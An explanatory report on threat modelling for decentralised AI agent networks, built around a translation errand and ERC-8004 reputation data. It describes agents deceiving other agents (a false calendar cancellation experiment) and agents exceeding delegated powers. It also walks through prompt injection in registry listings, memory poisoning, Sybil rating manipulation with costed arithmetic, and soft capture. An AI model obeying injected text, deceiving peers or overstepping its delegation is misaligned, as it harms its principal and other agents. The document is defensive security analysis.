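# Threat modelling for decentralised networks of AI agents: Sybil attacks, prompt injection, data poisoning and soft capture

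## How a decentralised agent network works and where it can be attacked

A decentralised agent network is a set of AI agents, run by different people or organisations, that find one another, pass on work and rate each other with no central controller. An agent is a language model with tools and usually a memory, which plans and acts in a loop on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The oldest protocol in wide use for such networks dates from 2024. Since no party can see or control the whole network, anyone who builds or joins one needs a threat model, a written statement of what needs protecting, from whom and under which assumptions, and what risk remains.

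### One task from lookup to feedback

Suppose a furniture shop in Lisbon receives a supplier's contract in Polish and asks its agent for a translation and a note of any unusual clauses. The agent's language model reads the request and writes a plan. It opens the contract using its tools, which are programs the model can call (here a mail client, a file store and a payment wallet). The agent's memory, a store of notes and past tasks that it searches before acting, contains nothing about Polish translators, so the agent has to find one.

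The agent queries a registry, a directory in which agents publish their identity and claimed abilities. Engineers call this step discovery. In the IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, the term covers both lookups before a task begins, such as reading a local file, and lookups during the task, when the agent finds that it needs help. The difference matters for security because the shop's owner can vet a list of suppliers in advance, but not a counterpart that the agent finds mid-task.

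The registry returns several translation agents. The shop's agent compares their self-descriptions and their reputation scores, which are computed from past feedback, and picks one. Choosing which agent receives a task or message next is called routing. The shop's agent then delegates the task, which means handing it over, along with the contract, to the chosen agent. The translation agent translates the text, judges that it is weak on contract law, and passes the clause check to a legal agent unknown to the shop. When the shop's agent receives the finished document, it pays and posts a rating for the next customer's agent to read.

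*What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide for the blockchain company Alchemy, describes nearly the same loop built from existing parts, including payment over x402, a protocol that settles an invoice inside an ordinary web request. Singh notes that teams also use the parts separately, adopting payment without the registries or registering identities without ever asking anyone to check the work.

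During this errand, the shop's agent read a registry listing, other customers' ratings, a delivered document and an invoice, all written by outsiders. An outsider also wrote the contract.

### What the three protocols provide

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to its tools and data sources. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth release of the specification, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). It was still the latest in September, when *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) described its break with earlier versions. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a stateless design in which each request includes its own protocol version, client identity and client capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. The web headers now include the method and tool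 names, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without opening the message. The release also tightens login, for instance by making clients check which authorisation server they are dealing with before they redeem a code. These changes govern who may call which tool, but the text that a tool returns still goes straight to the model.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send tasks. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026 with support for signed cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). More than 150 organisations back it. A valid signature shows who issued a card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent can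 do what the card claims. A2A also has no standard interface for registries, according to the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*, so each directory has its own terms of entry. The protocol does not cover a remote agent's inner workings, including which tools it calls on the customer's data, according to a walkthrough from the Agentic AI Foundation.

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard, still a draft in September 2026, that addresses whether to trust a stranger's agent, a question MCP and A2A leave to others. It defines three public registries on a blockchain. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a pointer to a registration file. The Reputation Registry stores clients' feedback. The Validation Registry would store independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no live deployment of it on the chains studied, and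 Singh reports that its developers have withdrawn it for rework. The Identity and Reputation Registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By mid-May they held more than 170,000 registrations across three blockchains, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the chain, had a valid file with at least one live service.

Feedback under ERC-8004 is a positive or negative number with two free-form tags and an optional link to a longer file, which may include proof of payment. Anyone except the agent's owner and operators may post it. An older revision, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer. Even with that rule, it warned that Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, were "still possible". Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the chain, as part of such schemes. The older revision also acknowledged that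 the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

### Who can see the work and who can stop it

The shop's contract went from agent to agent with nobody in charge. Developers can organise the same job in other ways, and their choice determines who can notice an attack. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) compares the main patterns, and the table follows its grouping.

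| Arrangement | Who divides the work | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central orchestrator | One controller | The controller, which can log every step | The controller, at any step |
| Shared memory ("blackboard") | Agents post subtasks and others claim them | Agents with read access, and the board's host | The host, by removing posts or closing access |
| Negotiated | The participants, by bidding or debate | Each participant, for the talks it joins | Participants, by withholding agreement |
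| Hop-by-hop | Each agent in turn | Each agent, for what reaches it; nobody sees the full chain | Each agent, for its own step only |

A central orchestrator gives security staff a checkpoint between agents and a complete log. It is also a single point of failure, and competing companies may not agree on who should run it. A blackboard removes the controller, but the board itself is still a central object that an attacker can target. Negotiation makes it hard for one bad agent to dictate the plan, but it takes considerably more messages and time.

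Hop-by-hop delegation has little overhead and leaves every operator independent. Laws and colleagues define it formally. Each agent *A* advertises a capability vector *c*(*A*) in a registry, which lists numbers for its skill at a fixed set of abilities. The user describes the task with a similar vector *c*(*Q*), and the task goes first to the agent that maximises the similarity sim(*c*(*Q*), *c*(*A*)). Language models make the later decisions. Each agent receives a bundle with the original task, the work completed so far and the work that remains. It does what it can, adds its result, rewrites the remainder, and picks a successor based on its neighbours' advertised abilities and a few similar past tasks from its own memory. When an agent judges that nothing remains, it sends the answer to the user. In this basic form, an agent has only the previous agent's report of the earlier steps, and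 it cannot check that the "original task" in the bundle is the one the user wrote.

Responsibility is also hard to assign because most current deployments run agents on the login credentials of a human or an existing service, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) observes. After a few hand-overs, an investigator may be unable to tell which agent did what. The paper also argues that security in these systems is non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system together. Testing the shop's agent, the translator and the legal agent separately would therefore not show whether the chain is safe.

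Agent networks can also fail with no attacker present, and a threat model needs those failures as a baseline. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), Chugh, Singh and colleagues had a professor's agent arrange a group meeting with the agents of up to seven teaching assistants, all of them honest. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the professor's model and a separate context for each conversation, every run with three or more assistants failed because the agent could not combine the replies. Using one shared context raised success with seven assistants from 0 to 90 per cent. In that set-up, the assistants' agents were free to talk to one another but communicated only through the professor's agent. A network with no formal controller can therefore develop an informal one, which would be a valuable target for an attacker.

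### The four attack families

A Sybil identity is one of many identities that a single party secretly controls. In the shop's network, a translation firm might register forty agents under different names and have them all praise its main agent. To the shop's agent, they look like forty satisfied customers.

Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish direct injection, which a user types in, from indirect injection, which sits in outside content such as a document or web page. Indirect injection is the main worry between agents of different principals. For example, a translator's registry listing could include an instruction for any agent that reads it to hire that translator and ignore the ratings.

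Data poisoning means corrupting stored or training data so that agents behave wrongly when they later use it. If a hostile legal agent reports that a one-sided penalty clause is standard in Polish contracts, and the shop's agent saves the remark to memory, the shop's agent may not flag that clause in the next contract. The saved remark contains no instruction, and the damage may come months after the attacker has left.

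"Soft capture" is not a settled technical term. Here it means gaining lasting influence over what a network routes to, accepts as true or verifies, without breaking its formal rules or taking formal control. It resembles regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the agency that supervises it. For example, a company could offer a free ranking of translation agents, good enough that most other agents stop consulting anything else, and then let its own translators gradually rise in the ranking. ERC-8004 makes this possible. According to Singh, its designers chose not to compute an official score, partly because people discussing the proposal feared that a single number would invite monopoly and gaming. Scoring is therefore left to outside services, one of which could itself become a monopoly. Capture is hard to distinguish from ordinary success because a ranking can be dominant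 simply because it is good.

Each attack can work alone, but they are more dangerous in sequence. An ERC-8004 registration file has a description field in natural language, so an attacker can use every fake identity to publish text that other agents will read. Merlini Ferrão (2026), in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, argues that injected text is worse on a blockchain than elsewhere because the record is permanent and reaches every agent that reads it. This overstates the permanence a little, since owners can overwrite some records, but the owner may be the attacker, and nobody else can remove the text.

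An agent that obeys such text may then write something false into its own memory, turning the injection into poisoned data. In the hop-by-hop model, an agent picks its successor partly from memory, so a false record that a translator did well last time sends that translator more work. Laws and colleagues freeze memory after a training phase, but a network that keeps learning from live tasks lacks that protection. The extra work brings in payments and ratings from real customers, which may be enough to keep the translator in business after someone finds and deletes the forty fake reviewers.

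### Why older peer-to-peer security falls short

Sybil attacks have troubled file-sharing networks since the early 2000s, and much of what engineers learned there still applies to agent networks, although the nodes exchange different things. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a file-sharing network has to locate a known object and a blockchain has to maintain a structured ledger, whereas an agent network has to spread open-ended descriptions of needs, abilities and intentions. A computer that requests a file by its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, can recompute the hash when the file arrives and discard the file if it does not match, but an agent that requests a translation has no equivalent way to check that the translation is good.

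A language model receives its principal's request, the registry listing, the ratings and the Polish contract as one sequence of text. A conventional program handles incoming data by fixed rules, and where data can slip into the commands, as in attacks on databases, programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the two separately. In a language model's input, markers show which part came from where, and developers train models to put the principal's wishes first. But this priority is a learned tendency that the right wording can sometimes overcome, and the surrounding software cannot enforce it inside the model. Designers also cannot simply ban free text between agents, because, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out, it lets agents take on tasks that nobody specified in advance. Merlini Ferrão proposes labelling text from the blockchain as external and removing known command phrases,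 but admits that new phrasings will get past the filter.

Some harmful messages contain no command that a filter could remove. Chugh and colleagues had one agent falsely tell another that an appointment in its calendar had been cancelled, which freed the slot the first agent wanted. When both agents ran on GPT-5.4, the deception worked every time, even though some of the deceived agents noted that they had not verified the cancellation. In pairings with Claude Opus 4.8, it worked in 20 to 30 per cent of runs, but the researchers had refined their wording only against GPT-5.4 and expect that further refinement would raise the figure.

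## Setting the scope: assets, trust boundaries and attacker assumptions

A threat model first identifies what needs protecting, then considers attacks. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* justifies this order by noting that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, even though failures there cause the most lasting damage.

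1. List the assets, meaning everything of value that an attacker could take, damage or bend to their own use.
2. Draw the data flows between agents, tools, memories and the registry.
3. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass from one party's control to another's.
4. State the attacker's goals, knowledge, powers and budget.
5. Rank the threats.
6. Record what the model assumes away, and what evidence would reopen each assumption.

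Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends a similar sequence for a company's own AI systems, starting with assets, then architecture and misuse, and finally data flows, boundaries and tool permissions. A threat model for an open network also needs to state the attacker's budget, because the price of each additional identity determines which attacks are feasible.

### The example network

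The example network has 100 honest agents, each with a different principal, and one of them is the Lisbon furniture shop's agent. The agents find one another through a public registry, where anyone can list an agent without proving who they are. A task can pass through at most five hops, or hand-overs, so up to five agents may handle it after the one that requested it. Customers rate finished work from 0 to 100, and everyone can read the ratings.

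One attacker has registered 25 extra identities, so the registry lists 125 agents and the attacker controls 20 per cent of them. "Honest" means only that an agent's principal is not working with the attacker. An honest agent can still make mistakes or obey an injected instruction.

Twenty per cent is mild by the standards of live systems. On the BNB Chain blockchain, Xiong and colleagues traced 96.3 per cent of all ERC-8004 feedback to suspected Sybil schemes. It is also common outside payment markets for one owner to hold many identities. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which found only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Running many agents is not an attack in itself, but it makes the number of agents a poor measure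 of how many people are behind them.

### Assets, data flows and boundaries

The shop's assets include its money, contracts and login credentials, which any security review would cover. It also has assets that exist only because agents act on what they read: sole control over its agent's instructions, a correct finished translation, and ratings that reflect real work.

An agent's position in the network is also an asset. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026), a study of 626 agents on a system called Pilot Protocol, found three agents with more than 25 connections each and 66 with none. An attacker who takes over one of those three can reach far more of the network than one who takes over a typical agent. Pilot Protocol encrypts its messages, so the researchers worked only from metadata, but they could still see the pattern of contacts between agents. A business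 may want to keep that pattern private as well.

Microsoft also advises teams to write down which actions a system should never take, whatever the benefit. For the shop, one rule might be that the agent never sends a contract to a supplier the owner has not approved. This rule would have stopped the agent from handing the contract to the unknown legal agent, but the shop would also have lost the clause check.

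A data-flow diagram shows the main components as boxes and the movement of data as arrows. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that transfers it. The diagram has to show the system as it runs, including the step where software assembles the model's input and outside text first appears alongside the owner's instructions.

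A trust boundary lies wherever data passes between parties. Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, in *The Agentic Kill Chain*, place one at every MCP server, because an agent that queries a server implicitly trusts the answer. They also point out that A2A can establish who is making a request but not why, so a compromised agent with valid credentials can still send harmful requests to its trusted partners.

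Identity can be a trust boundary even inside one company's pipeline. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) examines systems that recognise an agent by its place in the workflow rather than by a credential. When the orchestrator retries a failed call, these systems accept any process that answers from the right place as the original agent. The paper reports this weakness in 77 execution traces (52.4 per cent).

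The table applies the first three steps to the example network.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Assets at risk | What the recipient cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry to agent | Listings and self-descriptions | Choice of supplier, the agent's instructions | Whether the claimed abilities are real |
| Raters to reputation score | Ratings from 0 to 100 | Accuracy of the score | Whether two raters are separate parties |
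| Agent to next agent, up to five times | The task, finished work and remaining work | Confidential documents, correctness | Whether the task is still the one the user wrote |
| Tool or data source to agent | Documents and search results | The agent's instructions, correctness | Whether someone planted the text |
| Finished task to memory | Notes and records of past partners | Later decisions | Whether the note was true when saved |
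| Agent to payee | Money | The principal's funds | Whether the work is good, if payment comes first |
| Ranking service to agent | Recommendations | Independent choice of supplier | Whether the service favours its own agents |

### Choosing a frame for the threats

At each boundary, an analyst has to ask what could go wrong, and a frame is a fixed checklist for answering that question. The best known is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for ordinary software and named after six kinds of threat. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agent identity. The middle column below follows that paper, and the right column gives examples from the shop's network.

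| STRIDE category | Threat to agent identity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | One party runs many valid identities, or poses as an existing agent | 25 identities pass for 25 separate customers |
| Tampering | An agent runs a different or altered model behind the same identity | A translator earns good ratings, then switches to a malicious model |
| Repudiation | An owner denies responsibility for an agent's actions | The legal agent's owner disowns its advice |
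| Information disclosure | A model's weights or design leak | A rival obtains the translator's private model |
| Denial of service | Mass-created agents exhaust storage or bandwidth | Fake agents swamp the registry with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | An agent exceeds its delegated powers, budget or time limit | An agent hired to translate a contract also signs it |

The first row of STRIDE, spoofing, can mislead analysts. The usual remedy is a digital signature. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), a security design for agents, prescribes this and lists stolen keys as the remaining risk. But each of the attacker's 25 identities has its own valid key and passes the signature check, so an analyst who relies on signatures to prevent spoofing leaves the network open to the Sybil attack. The same design adds a seventh row for collusion and unexpected group behaviour, but offers no protection against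 them at the protocol level.

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) also identifies group behaviour as a gap in STRIDE. It proposes an alternative, MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers and lists the threats in each. Threats in the top layer include tampered registries, manipulated discovery, false ratings and inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do. All of these apply to the example network, so the list is a useful check on the table of boundaries.

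A simpler frame sorts threats by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Laws and colleagues use it for hop-by-hop delegation. Their attacker wants to learn what is in other agents' memories or configurations, make the system return wrong answers, or make it slow and expensive. They had to add evasion as a secondary aim, since an attacker may induce a harmless agent to carry out the harmful step and take the blame. The three properties describe the damage well, but not where the attack entered or how long it took.

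*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the system attacked and the attack's timescale. Only 6.3 per cent of the entries concern slow or deeply embedded attacks on coordination between agents, on the wider ecosystem or on governance. Chu did the sorting alone, so small differences between categories are unreliable, but this one is large. Chu also notes that a combination of individually authorised actions can cause harm, which an analyst working from a list of attack types will tend to overlook.

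The third option is to go through the attack surface by goal. The analyst lists every place where an outsider can write or act, and asks how an attacker could use each one to pursue each goal they might have. In the description field of a registry listing, for example, someone who wants more work can exaggerate, and someone who wants the shop's contracts can plant an instruction. This takes longer than STRIDE, and its results depend on the list of goals. Piccardo and colleagues offer a related frame, in which the analyst follows an attack through the agent's cycle of observing, deciding and acting. It suits prompt injection, but helps less with fake ratings, where an agent may reason correctly from false evidence.

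Soft capture is the hardest threat for all of these methods to find. In the earlier example, a company's free ranking of translation agents slowly comes to favour its own translators. The company uses its real name and valid keys, alters nobody's data, admits what it does, leaks nothing, blocks nobody and exceeds no permission, so it passes all six STRIDE questions. It also passes a check of confidentiality and availability. At most, its effect on integrity is questionable, because every translation may be acceptable and a ranking has no single correct order. A search by goal will find the threat only if "lasting influence over who gets work" is on the list of goals.

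The remedy is to list independent choice of supplier as an asset in step one, as in the last row of the boundary table. A fair objection is that a threat model full of speculation is of little use, and Reid and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed agents capturing shared infrastructure at scale. By contrast, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) argues that analysts should anticipate what is possible rather than wait for incidents. It proposes additions to the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit body for software security. For the example network, it is sensible to search by goal, use STRIDE to catch conventional faults, and keep soft capture in the model with a note that the evidence for it is still thin.

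### Which controls a deployer can apply

A network may have no one who can act on a threat once it is found. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, writing for the Australian government, sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can inspect, change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, either by agreement or as a condition of using a platform. Each controls only its own agents, but the rules can require joint security tests and set out how disputes are settled. The shared infrastructure can also enforce message formats or confine traffic to monitored channels. An open environment has no central authority. Agents interact with unknown parties, and shared standards bind only those who choose to adopt them.

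The defence against the 25 fake identities depends on the tier. A company that created every agent itself has a list of them, so the attacker would first have to break in or recruit an insider. A federated platform can check each member's legal identity when it joins and expel any that cheat. For open environments, Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person to one root credential, binding every agent to a visible principal, and looking for clusters of accounts that behave alike. The shop cannot impose any of these measures on a public registry.

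The shop can limit its own exposure by setting a policy on which strangers its agent may deal with, for how much money and after what checks. It can also cap the agent's spending and rate of action, and treat whatever a remote tool returns as untrusted. If a threat model for an open network lists "verify all participants" as a defence, it relies on a control that no deployer can apply alone.

An organisation's tier depends on how it chooses to deploy its agents, and the technology can be the same in all three. If the shop restricted its agent to ten translators who had signed up to common rules, it would be under federated governance, with better protection but fewer suppliers. Most companies are even more cautious. In consultations up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely set out to have agents coordinate, and that they limited customer-facing agents to narrow tasks. The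 example network is ahead of ordinary business practice, although some consumer agents already deal with strangers on the open web.

### Comparing attacker models

A claim that a defence works holds only for the attacker its designers assumed, and these assumptions differ widely between papers. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) studies how a persuasive agent can sway a group that is trying to agree. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) tests whether a second model can block harmful tool calls. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) concerns participants who train a shared medical model. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) presents a protocol for deciding whether an agent in an open market should pay a stranger.

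| Source | Identities | Collusion | Knowledge | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge | Not modelled | Not modelled | Nothing about the model that judges tool calls | Tool calls |
| Laws and colleagues | One or more malicious agents | Excluded | Advertised abilities, the task and work passed to the attacker | Answers, cost and speed, private memory |
| Abedini and colleagues | One or more malicious agents | Possible, under one attacker's command | The protocol and overall goal, but not the network's layout or other agents' prompts | The group's conclusion |
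| *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* | Any number of keys and accounts | Full | The current shared model | Influence over the shared model |
| Ramil and colleagues | Many, at negligible cost | Full, as a swarm | Complete view of the network | Identity and accountability |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentValve | Unlimited | Full | Public blockchain records | Payments and the trust that supports them |

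Each row of the table excludes some conditions. Ge excludes adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust their attack to it. Abedini and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot use prompt injection to rewrite another agent's instructions, and that all agents' models have equal reasoning ability. These are reasonable ways to isolate one question, but a deployer who adopts the resulting defence cannot assume it will work under the excluded conditions.

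Some exclusions rule out the Sybil attack, which works only if its identities follow a common plan. Laws and colleagues assume that malicious agents cannot collude. Under that assumption, the example's 25 identities become 25 separate attackers that cannot arrange to praise one another. The study is still useful, since even one malicious agent could make every task fail in some tests, but it cannot show how the network would fare against a coordinated group.

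The other route is to assume that every key belongs to a known and separate party. Laws and colleagues assume only that keys are correctly bound to *agent* identities, which stops one agent from posing as another but would still let one person register 25 agents with 25 valid keys. Preventing that requires binding keys to real people or organisations and limiting how many identities each can hold. The health-records design admits only participants approved by an issuer of credentials, and assumes that nobody compromises the issuer or colludes with it. Its protection against Sybil attacks therefore depends on the issuer vetting participants properly.

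A limit on the share of attackers can hide the same assumption. *Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric* (2026) assumes that fewer than a third of its language-model providers are malicious, a standard condition for systems that must reach agreement despite faulty members. The condition is easy to understand with four well-known providers, one of them hostile in the test. On a public registry, however, an attacker can raise its share by registering more identities. An attacker with *m* identities among 100 honest agents holds a share of *m*/(100 + *m*), which is 20 per cent for 25 identities and exactly a third for 50, enough to break the condition.

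The attacker in the example network therefore needs a full statement.

- **Goals:** to win paid work it does not deserve, obtain confidential documents, and gain lasting influence over who gets work.
- **Knowledge:** all listings and ratings, the rule that turns ratings into scores, any published defence, and whatever other agents send to its own 25. It cannot read private messages between honest agents, or their memories.
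- **Powers:** it coordinates all 25 identities perfectly, each with a valid key. They can offer services, post ratings, write any text, and delay or drop a task. The attacker adapts to defences.
- **Budget:** 25 identities and the ordinary fees for using them.

The threat model excludes stolen keys, forged signatures, a corrupt registry operator, tampering with the underlying language models and a second attacker. Each exclusion should be listed with the event that would require reconsidering it. For a corrupt operator, that might be a rating that changes after its author posted it. The attacker's budget of 25 identities is a working figure that the registry does not enforce, so any defence that succeeds against 25 should also be tested against 50 and 100.

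### Ranking threats by cost and value

Risk managers traditionally multiply the impact of a threat by its likelihood. Reid and colleagues treat risk as depending on both, and MAESTRO ranks threats in the same way. Microsoft argues that this multiplication fails for very large AI systems, because an event that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, and because a small likelihood makes a severe threat look safe to ignore. Microsoft would prioritise threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the response, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones.

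The argument from scale is weaker for a network of 125 agents, but another objection is that attackers choose when to attack, and will do so more often once it becomes profitable. If an analyst assumes a 1 per cent yearly chance of a Sybil attack and a loss of $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000. At 10 per cent it is $10,000, which may move the threat from the bottom of the list to the top. Without incident data, the analyst has no basis for either percentage, and the precise total hides this.

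Comparing the cost of an attack with the value at stake avoids the guess. An attack that costs *C* and brings in *V* when it succeeds is profitable if its success rate exceeds *C*/*V*. Xiong and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, measured a median fee for posting one top-value rating of $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base, another blockchain. One rating from each of the attacker's 25 identities would thus cost about $1.38 on Ethereum, plus the fees for registering the identities. If the attacker is after a translation job worth $200, the ratings cover their fees if they win it more than about once in 145 tries. Zhang and colleagues add that nothing in the reputation system limits *V* when an agent bases its payments directly on a public score.

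Fake ratings therefore rank high in the example network. Prompt injection does too, because planting an instruction takes one listing, and the possible loss is everything the agent that reads it has permission to send or spend. Leaked documents and completed payments deserve extra weight because the shop cannot reverse them on its own. Poisoning a memory takes more effort, as the attacker may first have to do a job well enough for the customer to save its advice. Soft capture is the most expensive attack, perhaps requiring years of running a useful service at a loss, but success would give the attacker influence over all 100 honest agents. Under Microsoft's rule it stays on the list, and the response is a periodic human review of who receives the work.

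The comparison works best for attackers who want money. A competitor or a hostile state may accept a loss, so for them *C* indicates only what they can afford. Probabilities are still useful when they come from observation or stated assumptions. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, about seven an hour, which is good evidence that agents reading public posts there will encounter such text. If the example network chose agents at random, independently at each hop, a five-hop task would reach at least one of the attacker's identities with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The real probability could be higher, because the attacker is trying to be chosen.

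## Estimating how cheaply fake identities can distort reputation

The shop's agent sees a translator's reputation as a single number, which an attacker with 25 identities can distort in several ways. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists the usual ones, assuming the attacker knows the scoring rules.

A dishonest translation firm can inflate its own score by having its spare identities rate its main agent. It can give rivals unfairly low ratings, which researchers call bad-mouthing. Several firms, real or fake, can agree to praise one another, as scientists do in citation cartels. When an identity has a bad record, the firm can drop it and register a new one, which is called whitewashing. The firm can also earn a good score honestly and then exploit it, perhaps repeatedly.

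Whitewashing harms honest newcomers too. If new identities are very easy to create, a network has to distrust all newcomers until they prove themselves, so a good translator that has just joined gets less work. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents a rating service called Cairn, which handles this by giving each agent a confidence figure separate from its score. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 out of 1 and a confidence of zero, and Cairn recommends no agent whose confidence is below 0.3. A translator whose score has fallen to 0.2 would still gain by registering again, because under Cairn's formula two new ratings are enough to pass the confidence threshold, and the translator can write both itself.

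### What the ERC-8004 study measured

Xiong and colleagues provide the most complete evidence on live agent reputation. They collected every event from the ERC-8004 Identity and Reputation Registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, fees and related payments. The reputation data included more than 150,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
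|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
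| Median fee for posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The Reputation Registry can return a plain average of the ratings from a chosen set of reviewers. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that this average must meet to count as a sign of trustworthiness.

1. **Commensurability:** the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. **Robustness:** a hostile minority cannot move the score arbitrarily.
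3. **Groundedness:** each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
4. **Economic soundness:** manipulating the score costs more than the manipulation can earn.

The registry failed all four. It failed the first because the value field accepts almost any number, and reviewers use it for marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Filtering by tag does not reliably separate these uses, because reviewers also disagree about what a tag means. The "review" tag on Ethereum had a median value of 4 and an upper quartile of 86, because some reviewers were marking out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent that averages marks from both scales will treat 4 out of 5, a good mark, as a very low one.

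On groundedness, between 98.7 and 100 per cent of records, depending on the chain, had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers checked the payment histories of reviewers on Base. Only 6.2 per cent had ever sent anyone a payment of the type that x402 uses. This test misses customers who paid from another wallet or used a free service, but it may also overcount customers because it includes payments to unrelated agents. Nobody checks attached proofs, so they don't guarantee that a review is genuine. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of the records with a payment proof, the same share as among records with no evidence.

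### How many fake ratings an attacker needs

The failure of robustness follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a translation agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, so that they add up to *nm*. An attacker posts one more rating, *v*, and the new mean is (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to the attacker's target *t* and solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

If an agent has 20 ratings with a mean of 85 and the attacker wants to raise the mean to 90, the rating needed is *v* = 21 × 90 − 20 × 85 = 190. ERC-8004 accepts this because it allows any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. The same formula works for lowering a score. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to zero. A longer record requires a more extreme rating, but the fee stays the same.

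In statistics, the breakdown point of a combined score is the smallest share of false inputs that can move it arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one false rating is enough however many honest ones there are.

An obvious repair is to cap ratings at a maximum, *V*. The attacker now needs several top ratings. After *k* of them the mean is (*nm* + *kV*)/(*n* + *k*), and for this to be at least *t*, *k*(*V* − *t*) must be at least *n*(*t* − *m*). The attacker therefore needs

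*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*V* − *t*), rounded up.

With a cap of 100, the example gives *k* = 20 × 5/10 = 10. As a check, the 20 honest ratings total 1,700 and the ten fakes total 1,000, so the average of all 30 is 2,700/30 = 90. At the Base median fee, the ten fake ratings cost $0.027.

Bad-mouthing takes even fewer fake ratings. If the lowest allowed rating is zero, the same reasoning gives *k* = *n*(*m* − *t*)/*t*. Lowering a rival's mean from 85 to 70 takes 20 × 15/70 ≈ 4.3 zeros, so five are enough. Honest ratings tend to be near the top of the scale, so a zero is much further from the mean than a 100 is.

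Most live agents are easier targets than the one in the example because they have few ratings, an average of 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. Xiong and colleagues applied the capped formula to ratings that appeared to be on a 0–100 scale. On each chain, the median agent needed one more top rating to reach 90, and 68 to 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted reviewers on Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95 per cent of agents had none and roughly nine in ten of the others had exactly one.

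### Why a median adds only a few cents

The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, and its breakdown point is 50 per cent. Suppose the 20 honest ratings are all below 100. If the attacker adds 19 ratings of 100, the median is still the highest honest rating. With 21 fakes, the median is 100. The attacker needs about as many fake ratings as honest ones, and on Base those 21 ratings cost less than six cents.

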